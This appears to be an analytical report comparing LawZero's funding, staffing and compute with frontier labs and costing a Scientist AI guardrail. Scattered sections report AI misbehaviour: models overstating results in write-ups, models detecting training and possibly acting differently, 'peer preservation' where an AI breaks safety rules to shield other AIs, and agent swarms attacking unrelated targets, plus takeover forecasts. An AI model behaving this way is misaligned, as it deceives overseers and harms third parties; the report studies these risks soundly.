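Scientist AI needs pretraining too, and most of the frontier labs' research on network design, data quality and keeping thousands of chips working together also applies to it. Its designers want to avoid agentic training, but they have to replace it with training for honest probabilities, and nobody knows yet whether that will take more compute or less.

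By the lower estimate, OpenAI spent $8 billion on research compute in 2025. If half of that compute was useful only for agents, the remaining $4 billion is still about 55 times LawZero's yearly budget on the three-year schedule. If agents took 80%, the ratio would be about 22. The agents' share doesn't close the gap by itself in either case, and both ratios understate the gap because they assume LawZero spends its whole budget on chips.

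It matters more for the larger figures in the table. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that demand was growing explosively, particularly for coding and agentic tasks, and much of the new hardware will serve those customers. Most of the $828 billion is the cost of running agents, along with a great deal of ordinary cloud computing and advertising, so it overstates what the world spends on developing them.

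### Budgets that renew themselves

The labs' bills are so large because of their customers, whose payments also help cover those bills. Citing the amended prospectus, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. At that rate, about 29 hours of revenue equals LawZero's entire government commitment. Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the first half of the year.

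Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By that count, building one of the two leading AI companies has used only about $10 billion of investors' money. That is about 46 times LawZero's government commitment, but far less than Anthropic's spending would suggest.

OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue in the third quarter, and investors cover the difference. They put in $122 billion in March 2026, and by November OpenAI was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors keep funding the company because its revenue is growing.

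LawZero can't raise money by selling shares because it is a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62 billion before fees. A nonprofit can borrow, but lenders want income that could repay them. Anthropic has that income, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the company's expansion that financing probably won't be the first thing to limit the growth of frontier compute. When LawZero's money runs low, it has to ask governments and donors for more, at least until it has a product that sells.

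The labs' large spending commitments are also a weakness. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Dividing that total by LawZero's grant would again compare different periods. An earlier version of the prospectus listed seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount, so it would have to pay for the chips even if sales disappointed. To cushion a shortfall, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

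The labs also can't keep tripling or quadrupling their compute indefinitely. In a simple example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total, so they could keep quadrupling it only if the industry sped up enormously.

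LawZero would fall further behind even if OpenAI's compute spending grew more slowly. The big cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. If OpenAI's compute bill grew by only that much in 2027, it would reach $85 billion. If LawZero's budget stayed at $73 million, OpenAI's compute bill would rise from about 680 times that budget to about 1,200 times.

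## Researchers, pay and AI labor

Anthropic has about 130 times as many employees as LawZero. The funding gap is wider: OpenAI's 2025 research budget was 260 to 440 times what LawZero can expect in a year from the two governments that fund it. The staffing gap is easier to narrow. If LawZero grew to 200 employees and Anthropic stopped hiring, Anthropic would have about 27 times as many. But LawZero would have to recruit them in a market where the labs pay many times more than it does.

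### Headcounts

LawZero grew from 15 staff at its launch to about 40 in July 2026. Ramadori told Patriquin that month that it could reach 100 within a year, which would mean adding about 60 people, more than it now employs. Hemmadi reported in February that LawZero's target was more than 200.

Some of the 40 don't do research. LawZero's *Team* page lists vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, operations and marketing alongside the research directors. It also lists people whose main jobs are elsewhere, such as the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These advisers presumably give LawZero only a little of their time.

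Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, nearly five times the 1,097 that the investment researchers at Contrary Research reported for 2025. Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year before November 2024, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was deliberately slowing its growth because "talent density beats talent mass". The slowdown evidently didn't last, but Anthropic's early growth suggests that LawZero's plan to more than double in a year is feasible for an organization with enough money.

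Anthropic's 5,300 staff include people in sales, legal and support. If half of the 5,300 did research, Anthropic would have about 66 researchers for every person at LawZero.

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to count, because OpenAI's stock market filing is confidential and DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give a partial view. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025. By April 2026 OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London, five times LawZero's total staff, and had leased an office there with room for 544. The subsidiary attributed £117.8 million of its costs to research and development, equal to about 45% of its administrative expenses. If the rest of OpenAI is similar, fewer than half its people are researchers, but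 the London office also handles sales and may not be typical.

### What the labs pay

The average Anthropic employee costs the company $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The monthly figure matches the $1.7 billion Anthropic spent on compensation in the third quarter divided by its headcount at the end of September. Anthropic was probably still hiring during the quarter, which would make its average headcount lower and the cost per employee somewhat higher. The average covers all kinds of staff, and senior researchers presumably cost much more.

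Lab researchers usually receive much of their pay as shares. The lab grants the shares at hiring and hands them over in installments, typically over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. In OpenAI's British accounts, share awards made up £168 million of the £258 million total staff cost, while wages and salaries made up £87.3 million. That averages about £794,000 in salary and £2.3 million in total cost per employee (about $3 million at $1.30 to the pound). With only 110 employees, a few very large awards could account for much of that average.

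A fast-growing company can pay people cheaply in shares, because granting them uses no cash and investors have been bidding up their value. LawZero has no shares to grant, and it couldn't match the labs on salary alone, since £794,000 is about 12 times the top of the pay range in one LawZero listing for a research scientist.

Even very large pay packages don't reliably keep researchers. In 2025 Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Kabir reports that the researcher left in September 2026, after a year. If the package followed the usual installment schedule, Meta never paid most of it.

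Researchers have continued to change jobs in 2026, and some have joined well-funded new companies. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April in what Fortune (2026) called Europe's largest seed round (a startup's first big sale of shares). That is five times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. Fortune also described a wave of prominent researchers leaving DeepMind for rivals. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google has been concentrating its AI leadership in California after delays and departures, and that some London staff are leaving. So LawZero can find researchers who are willing to change jobs, but it has to offer them more money or a better argument for joining than employers like Ineffable do.

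### The cost of 200 researchers

The best evidence of what LawZero pays researchers is a job-board listing, *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)*, with a range of C$80,000 to C$120,000 (about US$58,000 to US$88,000), though the range may be the job board's guess. LawZero's *Legal Counsel* posting offers a retirement contribution of 4% of salary plus another 8% for savings or bonuses, and researchers probably get something similar. With health insurance and payroll taxes included, an allowance of 25% on top of salary seems reasonable.

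The nonprofit Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) offers its research scholars higher pay, at $100,000 to $175,000 depending on seniority. These scholars do legal research, and frontier labs compete less for legal researchers than for machine learning researchers, so a machine learning nonprofit might well have to pay more.

The table compares the yearly cost of 200 people with the full government commitment, paid over three years (US$73 million a year) or five (US$44 million a year).

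| Basis for pay | Cost per person | Cost of 200 people | Share of budget over three years | Share of budget over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the LawZero listing, plus 25% | $91,000 | $18 million | 25% | 42% |
| LawAI's top salary, plus 25% | $219,000 | $44 million | 60% | 100% |
| Anthropic's average, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million | $257 million | 350% | 590% |
| OpenAI's British average, 2025 | $3.05 million | $610 million | 840% | 1,390% |

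At Anthropic's average pay, the whole government commitment would fund 200 people for about ten months and leave nothing for chips. At the pay rate in LawZero's listing, it would fund the same team with more than half the money left over, even on the five-year schedule.

The people LawZero most needs probably cost more than the listed salary, though. In its job posting *Senior ML Research Scientist*, LawZero asks for three to five years of deep learning research, particularly with frontier models, and proven experience of training or adapting them. The labs want the same people. If LawZero hired 180 researchers at the listed rate and 20 at Anthropic's average, the team would cost about $42 million a year, including $26 million for those 20. The $42 million would be 58% of the yearly budget on the three-year schedule and 96% on the five-year one, so LawZero can afford a handful of people at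 frontier pay but not a whole team.

### What a nonprofit can offer instead

LawZero's main attraction for researchers is probably Yoshua Bengio. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and is the most-cited living scientist in any field, according to his website. At its launch, LawZero (2025) also promised researchers a workplace that puts safety ahead of "commercial imperatives".

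Another attraction is the freedom to publish. LawZero has published its design and its formal safety argument, whereas a company has a reason to keep a valuable training method secret. This advantage could shrink as LawZero develops products, and it is already recruiting a lawyer who would help set up an intellectual property strategy.

Montréal has helped LawZero hire. Riehl reports that many of its researchers have connections to Mila. LawZero announced that its senior recruits include Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded the Quebec company Element AI, and Saine came from Mila. It is too early to judge whether Berlin will help with hiring. It might appeal to European researchers who don't want to follow Google's leadership to California, but Ineffable is recruiting in Europe too.

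There is less evidence that LawZero can hire from frontier labs. Some lab researchers do leave for nonprofits. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. His *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to it.

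Bengio appealed to such people directly in October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". LawZero doesn't seem to have announced a prominent hire from a frontier lab since then, though two months is a short time and not all hires are announced. So far, there is much stronger evidence that LawZero can recruit in Quebec than in San Francisco.

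Pay may not be the biggest obstacle. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can study the strongest models and run large experiments on them. With half its yearly budget, LawZero could rent about 1,400 H100 chips, which would be seven per person for a staff of 200. If about 60% of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 were for research, in line with its spending that year, it had the equivalent of roughly 130 H100s for research per current employee, including those in sales. Someone who cares only about safety could reasonably conclude that they would get more done at Anthropic.

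### The size of the safety field

LawZero also competes with other safety organizations for a small pool of specialists. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical questions. The count included safety teams at the labs. It is more than a year old and depends on which work counts as safety, so the number today could easily be much higher.

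Even so, 200 researchers would be a third of the technical safety field by McAleese's count. If LawZero hired them all from other safety groups, it would mostly be moving people between employers, and some of them might have been doing more useful work where they were. It would add more to the field by hiring machine learning researchers who don't yet work on safety. Mila's students and graduates are an obvious source, although they would need time to learn the subject.

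### AI as a second workforce

Headcounts leave out the growing part of the labs' research that AI agents now do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and are writing code faster and running more experiments. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up.

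Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through its Claude models, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can easily write more code than a problem needs. OpenAI cautions that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its coding figures.

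Speeding up coding speeds up the whole project by less, because researchers also spend time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and working out what the results mean. If coding takes up half of a project's time and agents make it eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding were only a fifth of the work, the project would go about 1.2 times as fast.

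LawZero can rent the same public models as everyone else. If each of 200 researchers used $50,000 worth of agents a year (an invented figure), the bill would be $10 million, more than half of their combined pay at the listed rate. A frontier lab can use its own models at cost, and can use new ones for research before releasing them to customers.

### Epoch AI's test

Scientist AI still needs new ideas, including an algorithm for contextualization, so LawZero would benefit most from agents that can invent training methods as well as write code. Epoch AI tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method.

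Epoch scored each model by the share of the human method's improvement it achieved, so a model that raised performance by three points where the human method raised it by 20 would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a small team that relied on agents would have to spend some of the time it saved checking their work.

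Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task either. Their results are hard to interpret because they already knew about the human method, so they had to implement it rather than invent it. The test is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were much better at carrying out research than at originating it, at least on this one task. Models are improving so quickly that the results may not apply to the agents LawZero can rent in 2027.

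### Whether AI labor helps LawZero catch up

AI labor may help small teams such as LawZero, which can't pay an engineer $1.28 million a year but can rent a coding agent on much the same terms as any other customer. If agents do most of the engineering, LawZero's disadvantage in hiring engineers matters less, and it can spend its salary budget on a few people with good ideas. Agents may be especially helpful with its mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof much more easily than it can judge a research idea.

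But cheap labor also makes chips more valuable. Once agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in a day, progress depends on how many of them a team has the chips to run, and the labs can run far more. The labs also benefit from a feedback loop in which better agents help them build the next generation of agents. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this loop the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. LawZero's own product helps it less in this way, because by design it wouldn't run experiments.

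Using agents also poses a problem for LawZero that a lab shares to a lesser degree. LawZero suspects agents of having hidden goals, yet they would be writing the training code for the system meant to guard against them. LawZero could have people review the most sensitive code, or use agents only where it can check the results automatically. Either precaution would reduce the speed gained from using agents.

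AI labor probably widens the gap between the labs and LawZero, measured as the ratio of what they get done. But it also lets LawZero's 40 people do more, which matters more for some purposes. For example, agents could help LawZero finish a useful tool for scientists sooner, even if the labs pull further ahead. A guardrail or a full alternative would have to keep up with the labs' agents, so LawZero would also need much more compute, or the labs would have to stop accelerating.

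## What it would cost to build a Scientist AI

LawZero could probably build a first guardrail for $20 million to $40 million, well within its budget. A strong scientific predictor trained from scratch would cost perhaps $270 million to $520 million, more than the $219 million that Canada and Germany have promised. A Scientist AI at frontier scale would cost billions. These estimates are rough because LawZero doesn't seem to have published a budget for any part of the system and some parts don't exist yet.

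### What the safety case proves

The formal safety argument for Scientist AI affects the cost because it rules out some shortcuts. Bengio and colleagues set it out in their July 2026 paper. They worry that training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that underestimates harm in just the pattern that would let some disaster past its own safety checks. Their main theorem limits the probability of this:

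probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They define R by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands, according to how far each one's answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Before training, when the network's numbers are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

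The proof is a few lines of algebra. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, severely harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might require its guardrail to make 100 wrong safety judgments about each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a neural network's mistakes aren't independent. If it misses the danger in one manipulative conversation, it will probably miss it in similar ones, so a single misunderstanding could produce thousands of the necessary errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem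 doesn't assume independence. That is true, but it leaves them without a realistic estimate of R.

The argument that C is small seems stronger. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favor dangerous predictors. They could still happen to share some feature that training does favor, and the theorem assumes rather than proves that this effect is limited.

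The argument also depends on starting from a randomly initialized network. An open-weight model has already learned from unlabeled human text, and often from rewards, so nobody can assume that dangerous versions of it are rare.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or compute, which are probably the most common reason a guardrail would fail. The paper argues separately that the Predictor will be accurate given enough data and compute, but it doesn't estimate how much is enough. LawZero will have to find out by experiment how big a model it needs.

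### Turning computation into dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for the cost of a training run:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The compute cost estimates below assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed of Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. They also assume 15% to 35% utilization, the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At the geometric means of both ranges (23% and $2.12), 10²⁴ operations cost about $2.6 million. The extremes are $1.2 million and $5.6 million, so uncertainty about utilization and rental prices alone could easily make the estimates wrong by a factor of two.

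The number of operations needed to train or run a model depends on the model's size and the amount of text it processes. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes two.

### Rewriting the training data

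Contextualization labels most statements as claims that somebody made, so the software doesn't have to determine whether they are true, but it does have to identify who made them. A blog post might quote a newspaper's summary of a medical trial, which gives it three layers of attribution, and many web pages have no clear author or date. The software also has to avoid labeling a claim as a fact, since the Predictor would then treat it as true. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and recommend checks for suspicious records.

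Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model reads 15 trillion tokens and writes a labeled version of the same length. That takes 2 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At an assumed 10% utilization, one pass through the data costs about $11 million. An 8-billion-parameter model could do it for about $3 million but would probably make more mistakes. LawZero will have to repeat the pass whenever it changes the rules significantly, although it can test each change on 1% of the data for about $110,000.

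The labels also make the text longer. Adding five words to every 20-word sentence would raise the cost of training by about a quarter. Using one label for a whole document would add almost nothing, but it would leave the quotations inside the document without labels of their own.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could use the same architecture, source data and compute as an ordinary language model. Contextualization adds information without removing any, so someone could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the Predictor how likely each continuation of a text is.

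This shows that the Predictor would have the same knowledge as a language model, but not that it would learn equally fast. A language model learns from every word in its training text, whereas a network that gives one probability for a whole statement might learn less from the same amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues treat equal cost as an engineering requirement, but they haven't tested whether it can be met. If it can, training a Predictor with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $16 million.

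The Explainer adds to this cost. During training, it proposes statements that might explain a passage, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and learns from the result. If the passage records a claim, one of the statements must be that the claim is true. For a passage in which a company says its drug works, for example, the Predictor estimates how likely it is that the drug works, and how likely other explanations are, such as a badly designed trial.

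How much this costs depends on how many explanations the Explainer writes. Suppose it is the same size as the Predictor and writes four explanations for a passage, each as long as the passage itself. Each token of explanation takes two operations per parameter to write, six to train the Predictor on, and another six to train the Explainer. If the Explainer did this for a tenth of the text, the total compute would be nearly double that of training the Predictor alone, and if it did this for all the text, about ten times as much. The estimates below assume a doubling, which is their least certain number.

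LawZero might be able to save money on the Explainer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer, which they call the generator, doesn't have to meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, which they call the estimator. The Explainer can produce misleading arguments as long as a neutral Predictor checks them. That suggests the Explainer could start from an open-weight model even if the Predictor can't, although the safety-case paper doesn't discuss this option.

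### Training without feedback from the world

Consequence invariance adds little computation, because it is mainly a rule about what training may use. It also saves some money, since LawZero doesn't have to pay people to rate answers or build practice environments for agents.

Building a Scientist AI means giving up useful feedback. A company can adjust a released model according to how customers react. LawZero can only record what happened after release, add the records to its next dataset and train again. It also can't choose between two versions of the Predictor based on which gives better results in use.

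LawZero would also have to test the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starting points and then searching for dangerous ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter model twenty times, on a trillion tokens each time, would cost about $5 million, including the Explainer. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since the search might have missed them.

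### How far the experiments have got

LawZero's published experiments haven't yet tested the parts of a Scientist AI. In the experiment described on its research page, researchers disturbed the internal signals of open-weight models while the models processed a particular sentence, either by switching some signals off, as developers often do during training, or by adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence it had been processing when they disturbed its signals.

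The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. This matters for safety because a model that detects signs of training might behave differently when it isn't being trained. But the finding is about ordinary language models, so it isn't evidence that contextualization works or that the Predictor is honest.

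Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales, but LawZero doesn't seem to have published results from a model trained on contextualized data. Be Giant reports that LawZero's first products, planned for 2027, will monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini. On that schedule, the first guardrail will almost certainly start from an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues say such a system could provide evidence about the approach, even though the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

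The most useful early experiment would be cheap. LawZero could train two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on the same trillion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with contextualized data and an Explainer. Rewriting the data would cost about $190,000, and the two training runs would cost about $370,000. LawZero could afford to repeat this many times. If the contextualized model were less accurate or no more honest than the ordinary one, spending a hundred times as much on a larger version would be hard to justify.

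### Budgets for the three roles

The cost of one successful attempt doesn't include the experiments that come before it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 23% of research compute at the Chinese company MiniMax and 10% at OpenAI. The table therefore multiplies the cost of one attempt by 4.4 for the low estimate and by 10 for the high one. LawZero is trying an unproven method, so the high estimate is probably more realistic.

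- **Guardrail.** LawZero trains an open-weight model on another 500 billion contextualized tokens. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token in the low estimate and 100 billion in the high one. Thirty people work on it for two years at $219,000 a year each, the higher nonprofit rate from the previous section. Experts label 100,000 examples of agents' actions at $50 each.
- **Scientific predictor.** LawZero trains a 70-billion-parameter system from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. A hundred people work on it for three years at the same pay, and scientific data and testing cost $10 million.
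- **Frontier-scale system.** The low estimate starts from the $390 million that GPT-4.5's final run probably cost. The high one starts from $2.5 billion, the rough estimate for OpenAI's final runs in 2026. Both add an Explainer and $120 million for rewriting 50 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model. Five hundred people work for three years at Anthropic's average cost per employee, and data and testing cost $100 million.

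| | Guardrail | Scientific predictor | Frontier-scale system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one complete attempt | $0.9–1.9 million | $44 million | $0.9–5.1 billion |
| All research compute | $4–19 million | $190–440 million | $4–51 billion |
| Staff | $13 million | $66 million | $1.9 billion |
| Labels, other data and testing | $5 million | $10 million | $0.1 billion |
| Total | $22–37 million | $270–520 million | $6–53 billion |
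| Multiple of the government commitment | 0.1–0.2 | 1.2–2.4 | 27–240 |

The guardrail estimate is the most robust, because one attempt would cost less than $9 million even if the Explainer had to work on all the text. In that case, an attempt at the scientific predictor would rise from $44 million to about $180 million, and the whole project would cost far more than LawZero could afford. LawZero could save money by training a smaller predictor for a single field, or by starting from open weights and giving up the formal guarantee.

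The low estimate for a frontier-scale system is probably too low to be useful. That amount would pay for a system the size of one OpenAI released in early 2025, and only if LawZero needed as few experiments as a company copying known methods.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai did with similar sums

MiniMax and Z.ai show what a small lab can do with about as much money as LawZero has. Both had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million. Each company trained and released several models, and MiniMax's included a video generator. The final training runs cost only about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. The $44 million for an attempt at a scientific predictor is somewhat more than either company spent on its final runs.

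Z.ai spent $216 million on compute alone in one year, about as much as the entire government commitment to LawZero. If LawZero spends half of that commitment on compute, it will have about $110 million for several years. That would have covered MiniMax's research compute for nine months or Z.ai's for six.

The companies could also learn from the frontier labs. A follower can read published research, skip ideas that have already failed and train its model on a stronger model's answers, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's 23% share for final runs fits the expectation of fewer experiments, but Z.ai's 12% doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu rightly consider the evidence inconclusive.

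LawZero has nobody to copy contextualization or the Explainer from. Training on Claude's answers would also be much less useful to LawZero than to a follower that wants its model to imitate Claude, because a Scientist AI would record each answer as something that Claude said and try to explain it. MiniMax and Z.ai are good evidence that a lab can build capable models for a couple of hundred million dollars, but only weak evidence that it can build a capable Scientist AI for that much.

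### Why LawZero might not need to match the labs

The labs' budgets matter less if LawZero can use what they and others have already paid for. Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens costs about $23 million, and perhaps $230 million with the experiments. Starting from an open-weight model avoids that cost, which is the main reason the guardrail in the table is so cheap.

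LawZero might also leave the large training runs to companies that build its method into their own models, as Saine has suggested. It would then need to pay only for a convincing demonstration, and a company already planning to train a new model could contextualize its data for a small part of the total cost. Regulators could encourage this by requiring an independent guardrail for certain agents. Insurers might too, since Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI.

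Judging an action is often easier than choosing one. An agent that reorganizes a hospital's records has to understand the database, write the code and deal with whatever goes wrong. A guardrail that couldn't write the code could still detect that it deletes the only backup. It can also use more computation to check a suspicious action than the agent used to choose it.

I expect these advantages to be enough for LawZero to build a useful guardrail on far less than a lab's budget. They give much less reason to think LawZero could keep a guardrail working well against the best agents.

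### Problems with borrowing a model

A guardrail made from an open-weight model may have the same faults as the agents it watches. One example in *AI Safety* is "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. A guardrail with that tendency could approve the actions it was meant to block. Further training on contextualized data might remove the tendency or just make it harder to see. LawZero's formal argument would apply to this problem only if the Predictor were trained from scratch, which would cost more.

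Adoption by the labs has a similar weakness. A lab could cheaply label its data in LawZero's way and then continue the reinforcement learning that makes its agents useful. The result might be somewhat more honest, but it wouldn't be a Scientist AI. To persuade a lab to do more, LawZero would probably have to show that the whole method works at a scale the lab takes seriously, which could mean first paying for something like the scientific predictor.

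Open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. If the delay is six months and LawZero takes another three to turn a new open-weight model into a guardrail, the guardrail would be nine months behind the newest agents. Repeating the final training twice a year would cost only a few million dollars, plus the cost of new tests. More money could shorten LawZero's three months, but it wouldn't make other companies release their models sooner.

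The delay matters more for some kinds of harm than others. A nine-month-old guardrail will probably still recognize an attempt to wipe a disk, but it is much less likely to spot a new kind of software attack that the agent has invented. A good guardrail would be most valuable against these new attacks.

### The cost of checking every action

Running a guardrail could cost far more than building one. Suppose an agent uses 100 billion parameters per token and each action involves 2,000 tokens of new text. The agent then needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per action. A 32-billion-parameter guardrail that reads the same text and answers immediately needs about a third as many. The design calls for the guardrail to estimate the probability of harm both if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't, but it can reuse most of its work for the second estimate.

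A more careful check uses the Explainer. If it writes eight explanations of 500 tokens each, and the Predictor evaluates all of them with and without the action, the check takes about 2.2 times as much computation as the agent itself. The guardrail could save this check for doubtful cases. If 5% of actions needed it, the guardrail would add about 42% to the agent's compute.

If 40% of Anthropic's compute bill of about $40 billion a year went to serving customers, and half of that was for agents, checking the agents would cost about $3.3 billion a year. That is about 15 times the government funding committed to LawZero, so the labs or their customers would have to pay. *AI Safety* also recommends independent verification and operational controls around the Scientist AI, which would add to the cost.

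Reviewing false alarms could cost more than the computation. Suppose that ten of every million actions are harmful, and that the guardrail catches nearly all of them but wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. For every million actions, the guardrail would raise about 10,000 false alarms, a thousand for each harmful action. If a person could review each for $5, the reviews would cost $50,000, about 20 times as much as the agents' own computing.

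Some harms also consist of several steps that each look acceptable. An agent might open a customer database, compress a folder and email a contractor, and only the combination would be a data leak. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk of each action doesn't automatically limit the total risk, so the guardrail would have to track what the agent has already done.

In this example, a careful check of every action would cost about $5,000 per million actions. If it cut false alarms by only a fifth, it would save $10,000 in reviews, about twice its cost. A company that buys a guardrail may therefore want a large, accurate one that checks most actions carefully, rather than the small, cheap one that LawZero can most easily build.

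## How long a slowdown would have to last

If agents become dangerous in mid-2027, the frontier labs would have to slow down by about a year for a Scientist AI guardrail to be ready in time. A strong scientific predictor would need a slowdown of two and a half years, and a frontier-scale system four and a half. If agents don't become dangerous until late 2029, the guardrail would need no slowdown and the predictor would need three months.

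These numbers come from a simple model built for this report. Several of its inputs are guesses, so the differences between the roles are more reliable than any single number.

### The gap between two dates

The model starts from a subtraction:

D = max(0, T_S − T_A)

T_S is the date when a Scientist AI is ready for its job, and T_A is the date when agents become dangerous enough that people need it. The slowdown needed, D, is the time from T_A to T_S, or zero if the Scientist AI is ready first.

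T_S depends on two kinds of work, serial research and scaling. Serial research has to be done in order. For example, LawZero can't plan its second experiment on contextualized data until it has seen the results of the first. Scaling means hiring people, renting chips and running large training jobs. More money can greatly shorten scaling but does little to speed up serial research.

Both dates stand for gradual changes, though the model treats each as a single day. Agents have already broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack, and a guardrail that catches half of such attempts would still be worth having.

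### When agents might become dangerous

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

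The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is a reasonable choice for T_A, because a lab could then let AI design its next model. Bengio told Wiblin that using untrusted AI this way is the most dangerous bet the companies are on track to make.

The group's full model, adjusted to match recent evidence, gives a median date of February 2027. Its simpler method of extrapolating AI's "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. When the group instead extrapolates lab workers' estimates of how much AI helps them, it gets mid-2028. July 2027 therefore seems a fair early date.

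Anthropic's chief executive reached a similar date through different reasoning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027.

These forecasts are shaky. The biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's update was one report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

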